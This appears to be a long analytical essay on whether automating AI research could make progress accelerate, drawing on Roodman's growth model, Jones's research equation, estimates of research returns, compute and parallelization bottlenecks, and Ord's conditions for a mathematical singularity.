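The most careful case for a smooth acceleration comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a fixed curve and treated the gaps as errors. Roodman built chance into the process, so that a plague could set the whole later course of history back. He modelled the growth rate of world output roughly as

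growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

where *y* is output, *s* reflects investment and *δ* reflects depreciation. If *B* is zero, growth doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If it is positive, larger economies grow faster. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the first term by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does so is about 1 in 10^69.

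Roodman took the infinities as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. He did not take them as a forecast, because infinite output would break the laws of physics. When he tested the model, he found that it predicted too little growth during the industrial revolution, and that output since 1960 has fallen further and further behind its predictions. Fitting the same model to population alone moved the median predicted date of the explosion to 2175.

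All of these fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, argued in a 2020 essay that the ancient figures are too unreliable to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Kremer's population estimates for the years before 200 BC, for example, come from archaeology and anthropology. Kremer acknowledged that the people who compiled them may have been influenced by a theory of growth, but he thought their theory, in which population levels off between great inventions, would have made the estimates fit his model less well. Output figures don't provide an independent check, because for most of history nearly all growth in output reflects population growth.

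Roodman partly addressed this concern by varying the ancient output figures. Lowering them, by as much as 63% for the earliest, moved the median date only to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. But each test shifts all the old figures in the same direction, whereas Garfinkel's worry is about the shape of the curve between them. On present evidence, the long acceleration is real, but its shape is uncertain. The shape matters for prediction because a smooth curve can be extended into the future, while another jump would need a new cause.

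### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution, biological or technological, uses the methods from each stage to create the next, so progress is exponential. He adds that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more useful, which raises the exponential growth rate itself. In his account, each method eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in computing, and a new one replaces it.

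His strongest numbers come from computing. In a 2001 essay, he reported that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. That growth is faster than exponential, but it comes from a single industry that was attracting more and more money and engineers.

The wider claim depends on lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. As Sandberg describes, the physicist Theodore Modis collected such milestones from various sources and fitted an S-curve to them. The curve put the present at about the midpoint, where acceleration ends. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis criticised Kurzweil's method and objected that the data points were not independent.

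Sandberg raised the more basic problem that people know more about recent events, find them more dramatic, and can easily pick milestones that fit a theory, even without meaning to. Someone who lists the telephone, television and internet as separate milestones, but counts thousands of years of improvement in stone tools as one, will find acceleration whether or not change sped up. The lists are much weaker evidence than the population data, whose compilers at least had to count the same thing in every period.

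### The last 150 years

Income per head in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for around 150 years, doubling roughly every 35 years. Roodman gives an average of 1.7% since 1820. The United States has been at or near the technological frontier for most of that time, so its growth can't have come simply from copying richer countries. Electricity, antibiotics and computers arrived during this period, and none permanently raised the growth rate.

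Some economists doubt that productivity has grown even at a steady percentage rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate slowly falls. The yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like Hanson's jumps than Kremer's loop. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about constant increments and finds that professional forecasts fit it too.

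Steady growth is odd because the number of researchers has risen. The eighteenfold increase in chip research that Thorstad cited comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, whose 2020 paper concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, explains that the economists divided research spending by the pay of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers. Since chips improved at a steady pace while that number grew, each researcher's contribution halved about every ten years.

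Bloom and his colleagues estimated how quickly research got harder as productivity rose in the whole US economy between 1930 and 2015. Roodman reports their estimate as an exponent of 3.1, which means that each time productivity doubles, another 1% of growth takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as much research. On this view, 2% growth has lasted because countries kept adding researchers fast enough to make up for harder problems. EIG notes that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, which can't happen many more times.

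EIG also describes newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues that reaches a different conclusion. Using more than four decades of data on US firms, they found that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that ideas still help the firms that have them to grow. But something else has been slowing growth at all firms at once. EIG suggests that ideas may be spreading more slowly between companies, the supply of workers may be growing more slowly, or large firms may have political protection. The study relies partly on patents, and a patent today may represent a smaller advance than one from 1980. Still, if Fort and her colleagues are right, adding many more researchers wouldn't address the cause of the slowdown, because the economy isn't short of them.

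### Could machines restart the loop?

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argued that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity in von Foerster's equation, and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. In Kremer's model, richer societies eventually stop turning extra output into extra people. A company that can run AI researchers on rented computers can keep turning extra income into researchers by renting more computers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that von Foerster's kind of growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, in which AI systems add to the workforce that improves them. If AI restores the link from output to researchers, the thousands of years before 1960 are a better guide to future growth than the 150 years of steady growth.

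Restoring the link may not be enough. Suppose productivity and output both double, and a country spends the same share of its income on machine researchers at the same price. It can then afford twice as many, but Bloom and his colleagues estimate that it needs 8.6 times as many to keep productivity growing at the old rate. Productivity growth would therefore fall to less than a quarter of that rate. It would keep its old pace only if machine researchers became much cheaper or more capable, or if machines did so much other work that output rose far more than productivity.

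The last possibility can make a large difference. Roodman also analysed a model in which output feeds back into all four of labour, skills, capital and technology. Growth in this model can still explode when ideas get harder to find as quickly as the whole-economy data suggest, provided that fixed natural resources play only a small part in production.

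## When does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Bloom and his colleagues estimate that research across the whole US economy gets harder too quickly for a feedback loop between productivity and researchers to accelerate by itself. AI research might behave differently. Most models of its feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### Jones's research equation

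Applied to AI, the equation describes how fast software improves:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. When *A* doubles, a given level of AI ability takes half as much compute, meaning computing hardware and operations. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is the amount that *A* gains per unit of time.
- *L* is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
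- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed staff improves the software by a constant percentage each year. If it is above 0, the percentage falls as the software gets better.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1, and 100 human researchers double the efficiency of their software in a year. The same 100 people will need two years for the next doubling and four years for the one after that. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to double its staff every year.

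When growth is steady, *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *L*. This ratio, *r*, is the returns to research effort, or the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If software efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled five times, *r* would be 1.2. Bloom and his colleagues' exponent of 3.1 for the US economy corresponds to an *r* of about a third, if *λ* is 1.

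### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research. Research labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*, the definition that Ord discussed, with *C* for the available compute. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If the laboratory buys no more computers, *C* is constant and only *A* changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate then rises with *A* if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, AI keeps improving AI, but more and more slowly.

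This makes the reply to Thorstad precise. Ideas get harder to find whenever *β* is above zero, but progress still accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*.

Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. With *β* = 1, that is about 87% as long if *r* is 1.2, and about 115% as long if *r* is 0.8.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
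| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient. Progress is then four times as fast as at the start if *r* is 1.2, and a quarter as fast if *r* is 0.8. The difference is much harder to see early on, when the second doubling comes only about three months sooner with the higher *r*.

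### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence and estimated a range of 0.5 to 2, after allowing for the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists some of the underlying figures, which are about 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for a class of programs it calls problem solvers.

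The most detailed estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and software quality by existing estimates of how quickly efficiency had improved. Their Bayesian analysis, which assigns probabilities to a range of plausible values, produced central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

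The 90% interval for language models is about 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would slow down.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort. For example, a count of language papers omits the computer vision work that inspired the "residual connections" used in language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. By their figures, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, their estimate of *r* is just under 1. This measure also omits relevant work, since OpenAI uses ideas from universities. Research effort outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

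Another uncertainty is what *A* measures. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the formula *L* = *C* × *A* fits efficiency in running AI, because halving the computing power each copy needs lets a laboratory run twice as many. Yet existing estimates of *r* use efficiency in training AI. A laboratory that trains more efficiently gets a better system, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true value of *r* could be higher.

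### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to project how quickly AI progress could accelerate after full automation. They averaged the three fields to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of progress in training efficiency. After about 17 months, or eight or nine doublings, progress would be ten times faster than today.

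The projection assumes that AI does all the research, that *r* stays constant, and that nothing else slows progress. It also depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, while the data mainly constrain their ratio. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. Setting *λ* to 1 and keeping the same *r* lengthens the projected time from 17 months to about 23, so the projection is fairly robust to this problem.

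The time needed to reach the tenfold pace is much more sensitive to *r*. With *β* unchanged, it is about two and a half years if *r* is 1.2. If *r* is 1.05, it is about ten years, and the software would have to become almost 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient in that time. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumed that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude remain between full automation and the limits of efficiency. If they are right, a loop with *r* at 1.05 would accelerate for a while but never reach the tenfold pace.

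Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation that draws the initial speed-up, the strength of the feedback and the distance to the limits from wide ranges. They put the chance that progress accelerates after automation at 60%. The simulation gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years. These odds mostly reflect the ranges they chose, but unlike the 17-month projection, they account for a limited supply of improvements.

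### More copies or better researchers?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the idea that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If research labour is a single quantity, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so treats the efficiency of AI researchers and the share of research tasks they can do as separate quantities.

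AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more AI labour for the tasks AI can do, but people still have to do the rest. Some of those tasks are weak links, meaning essential tasks that are hard to automate and so limit total output. With Tadepalli's value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour raises research output about sixfold if it covers half of the tasks and about 370-fold if it covers 90%. If only the share of tasks grows, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

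Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns to research effort exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimated returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations.

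The even odds show little more than that lasting acceleration is possible. The more useful result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency accelerated for good, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of progress in efficiency differ about tenfold, so measuring it better would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on anything else in the model. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but acceleration can still sustain itself if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

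### Software, chip design and chip factories

Software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought describes three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each could sustain accelerating progress alone, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles:

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Estimate of *r* | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes better algorithms and makes better training data | About 1, perhaps slightly more | About 50% |
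| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the machines that make them | About 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with the help of robots | Above 1 | About 80% |

The figure for chip technology is high even though chip research has become much harder. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cited is only about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same years. That makes *r* about 5, which is also where Forethought started. Forethought lowered this to 3 because human thought is only part of what goes into chip research. It then raised the figure to 6 because better chips allow more capable AI as well as more copies of it, which might double *r*. Finally, it cut the figure to 4 because easy improvements are running out. Every adjustment is a judgement, and Forethought's 65% shows that it puts little weight on the result, since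 an *r* of 4 would be far above the threshold.

For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so *r* starts at about 1. Any improvement in the robots raises *r*, and scarce raw materials would lower it.

When several loops run together, their values of *r* add up. Forethought therefore gives about a 75% chance that software and chip technology would accelerate together, and about 90% for all three loops. The combined odds aren't higher because the loops could fail for the same reason, for example if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research.

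A loop with a high *r* can still be slow if its generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, is long. A laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually takes years to deploy because it depends on factories and construction. This is why most of the debate concerns software, which has the weakest case for acceleration but the shortest generation time.

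### Experiments need computers

A researcher with an idea for a better algorithm usually has to test it by training models, which takes compute. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of computers stays the same, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that whether this would stop an acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thought can replace compute in research. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better, and the condition for acceleration is still that *r* exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the available compute limits useful research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to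 find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If thought and compute are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

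But the largest models also grew over those years, so experiments close to that size needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra thought adds nothing without extra experiments.

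The data can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has better data behind it, but it changes when the calculation includes the size of the largest models, which should make no difference.

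An elasticity of exactly 1 would still count against a software explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If compute stays fixed, only the other third can grow, so the effective returns are a third of *r*. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to 0.4 to 0.6.

One reply is that a ceiling can be high. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. That speed-up would fade if ideas kept getting harder to find. If *λ* and *β* were both 1 and each doubling had previously taken 12 months, the first five doublings would take about a year in total, the sixth about another year, and the seventh about two. About five years of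 progress would still happen in one year, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

Another reply is that large experiments may not be necessary. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and AI might find better ways to do this. More efficient software does not solve the problem by itself. It reduces the compute an experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more powerful, so experiments have to be more powerful to match them.

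### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The estimates of *r* treat an algorithmic improvement as equally useful however much compute a laboratory has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training transformers, the design behind modern language models, and LSTMs, the design they replaced, at different scales. They compared how much compute each design needed to predict text to a given accuracy. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loose standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach.

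The benefit of some improvements doesn't depend on scale. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a model during training, appeared to have the same advantage over an older method at every scale. But much of the value of the transformer, one of the largest advances in the field, came from the growth in compute that followed. Some of the software gains behind estimates of *r* from those years may therefore have depended on more computers. If compute stopped growing, *r* would be lower than the historical estimates.

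Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme example. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *T* is the compute used for training, so better algorithms (a higher *A*) can raise capability without limit. Suppose instead that capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until the laboratory buys more computers.

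They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as many academic researchers already do. Economists call this directed technical change. The argument is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. Josephson's team also found, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to discover and validate, which makes software-only progress harder.

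### Limits on parallel work

Automation could suddenly create an enormous research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems. In Jones's equation, adding researchers speeds up progress without limit, so enough of them could double the efficiency of AI software in ten minutes.

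Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. For example, a robot factory will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it hires today, because the engineers have to propose changes, make them, test them and then build on the results. Some steps in training an AI model also have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers are useful only if they have different plans, learn from one another's results and can fit their work together.

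Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and distinguishes three cases according to how fast they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on *r* still applies.
- If they improve faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
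- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. This is a one-off speed-up.

AI researchers have some advantages here, since new copies start with everything the original knows and can share code and records without years of training. This could greatly increase the number that can work together, but that number would still have to keep rising afterwards for the speed-up to continue. The groupthink objection to a company of Avas also applies. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human ones.

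There is hardly any evidence on which case is right. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found early improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than people's did. The agents may have got in one another's way, or they may have used up the ideas they were able to find. To find out which, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, and checking whether better coordination tools raise the number that can usefully take part.

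### Multiplying along the loops

Shortages of compute, dependence on scale and limits on parallel work each weaken a link between better software and faster research. Cunningham and colleagues developed a way to analyse these links without assuming that AI has replaced all human researchers. They give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a feedback loop gives its strength, and adding the strengths of separate loops gives the total. Progress accelerates when the total is above 1.

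Their basic model has two loops. In one, better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5. If a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the loop through AI has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.7%, the loop through AI strengthens to 0.56. The total is then 1.06, and progress accelerates.

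The condition that *r* exceeds 1 is a special case. In Jones's equation, the direct loop has strength 1 − *β*. With *L* = *C* × *A*, a 1% rise in efficiency also raises research labour by 1%, which speeds up discovery by *λ*%. The total strength is therefore 1 − *β* + *λ*, which is above 1 exactly when *λ* is larger than *β*, and so when *r* exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities: the returns to research effort, how much research effort responds to AI capability, and how much capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. The estimates of *r* cover only the first. If a 1% rise in efficiency leads to only 0.5% more research effort, *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. The second quantity is the hardest to measure, because it depends on how useful a smarter AI is to a laboratory that also needs people, data and experiments.

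Elasticities can change as AI improves, so an acceleration may stop. For example, if training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stops a "growth spurt" and consider one likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

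Extra loops can also push a system over the threshold. If AI reduces the compute needed to run it, the same computers can run more AI researchers, and a company that earns more from better AI can buy more computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds the loops between laboratories, which copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools. Suppose that a 1% improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement of 0.6% at the same laboratory and 0.5% at the other. Neither laboratory's own loop would sustain an acceleration. But if both improve by 1%, each gains a further 1.1%, and the gains grow with every round. A company that measured only the effects of its improvements within its own laboratory would wrongly conclude that they were dying out.

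## Can the acceleration reach a mathematical singularity?

In Jones's equation, software efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date if AI does all the research and *r* is above 1. With Chan and colleagues' figures, that date would be about 19 months after full automation. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the pattern must break before then. Ord worked out what reaching infinity would require and found that the usual equations make it look too easy, because they leave out the time each round of improvement takes.

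### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Most models of the feedback loop come down to one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*s*

Here *A* measures the ability or efficiency of AI, *k* sets the overall speed, and *s* determines how much a rise in *A* speeds up further gains. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, *s* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is. (Ord uses the letter *r* for this exponent, so his *r* is not the returns to research effort.)

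If *s* is 0, *A* grows by a constant amount each year, and if *s* is 1, it grows exponentially. Any higher value leads to a mathematical singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), showed that the singularity comes later as *s* approaches 1. If *A* and *k* both start at 1, *A* becomes infinite at time 1 when *s* is 2, at time 10 when *s* is 1.1, and at time 100 when *s* is 1.01.

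This makes it look as if all super-exponential growth must end in a mathematical singularity. But that is only true of powers of *A*. Kurzweil's double exponential growth is an exception, and Ord gives an equation that produces it:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

The percentage growth rate, log *A*, keeps rising, but *A* is finite at every date. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. If d*A*/d*t* were *A*² instead of *A* log *A*, *A* would become infinite after half a unit from the same starting value.

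To find out whether a growth law reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time that *A* spends on each small step of its climb. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the total is

*t*(∞) = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from the starting value of *A* to infinity

Growth reaches a mathematical singularity if infinitely many steps take a finite total time. This happens when *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*², because the later steps go by so quickly. At a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, each step is still quicker than the last, but the total time grows without limit.

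Growth laws of this kind occupy a narrow band, since growth at a rate of *A* × (log *A*)² already reaches infinity in finite time. Ord suggests that AI research could fall within this band if *A* is the number of AI researchers and they learn from one another, so that each contributes slightly more as *A* grows, in proportion to log *A*. Kurzweil made much the same argument in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec. But if ideas also became harder to find, as they usually do, growth could easily drop below the band.

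Moravec's earlier *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) shows that modest assumptions can produce a mathematical singularity. In one version, the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to the world's knowledge, so total computing power rises with the square of knowledge. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to that total power, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. If total power instead rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

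### The time each round takes

In all these equations, an improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to find the improvement, build it into a new system, train that system and put it to work. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where the sound has to cross the room before it is amplified again. If the room is 30 metres long, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are too short to hear, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

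The length of a step is the generation time. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite at that date. Suppose each round takes a month, and successive rounds multiply *A* by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. After six months *A* is about nine quintillion times its starting value. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but *A* remains finite after any number of months.

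Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let *T*ₙ be the time that round *n* takes and Δ*A*ₙ the amount it adds to *A*. There is a mathematical singularity if and only if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite

In words, the rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and together they must raise *A* beyond every limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition and the second the boundlessness condition.

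Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many rounds fit into about 100.6 years, and *A* becomes infinite even if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. A curve becomes vertical only if its rise divided by its run becomes infinite. Ord argues that larger gains can't do this alone, and that the run has to shrink to zero.

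Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model, in which better software starts to help research only after a fixed delay. Any delay removes the mathematical singularity, but progress is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' value of *r*, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had reached 100 times its starting efficiency would reach 10,000 times 6.4 months later, and 100 million times 6.4 months after that. The proof depends on AI labour always arriving late, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.

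Economic models can still produce a date for a singularity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Ord advises treating the date at which a model reaches infinity as a deadline by which something outside the model must have taken over.

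### Solomonoff's doublings

The speed explosion that Chalmers traced to Solomonoff meets both of Ord's conditions. Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

Suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because people have to make and install new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks without this limit, but it takes a month, and so does every doubling after it.

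| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | – | About 262,000 |
| 6 years | – | About 1.1 billion |

The two cases look the same for almost four years. After that, the minimum makes growth exponential rather than explosive, though the rate is still 4,096-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start.

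The speed doesn't have to double with each generation of machines to reach a mathematical singularity. Ord credits Moravec with showing that a singularity also occurs if the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times and so on. If the second is 2 times as fast, the third 3 times, the fourth 4 times and so on, the total time grows without limit.

The original argument, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was slower and included money. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this progress would speed up in proportion to the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members:

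d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the community, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is spending on AI. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. If *R* is 0.1, this takes 11.1 years. If *R* is 0.01, it takes 21.5 years, so a budget 99% smaller makes it take less than five times as long.

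Solomonoff didn't expect the acceleration to reach a singularity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and that "infinity is a bit high". But he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

### How short can a round become?

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly can't approach zero. Some feedback loops in AI development are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless the underlying model also improved. Improving the main training run takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

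Developers can reduce training time, so it does not set a fixed minimum on how long each improvement takes. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the training time of a leading system at about three months. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed, a laboratory can train a more capable system in the same three months, or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought estimated that software efficiency has to double about five times to make research twice as fast, and a sixth time to halve the training time as well.

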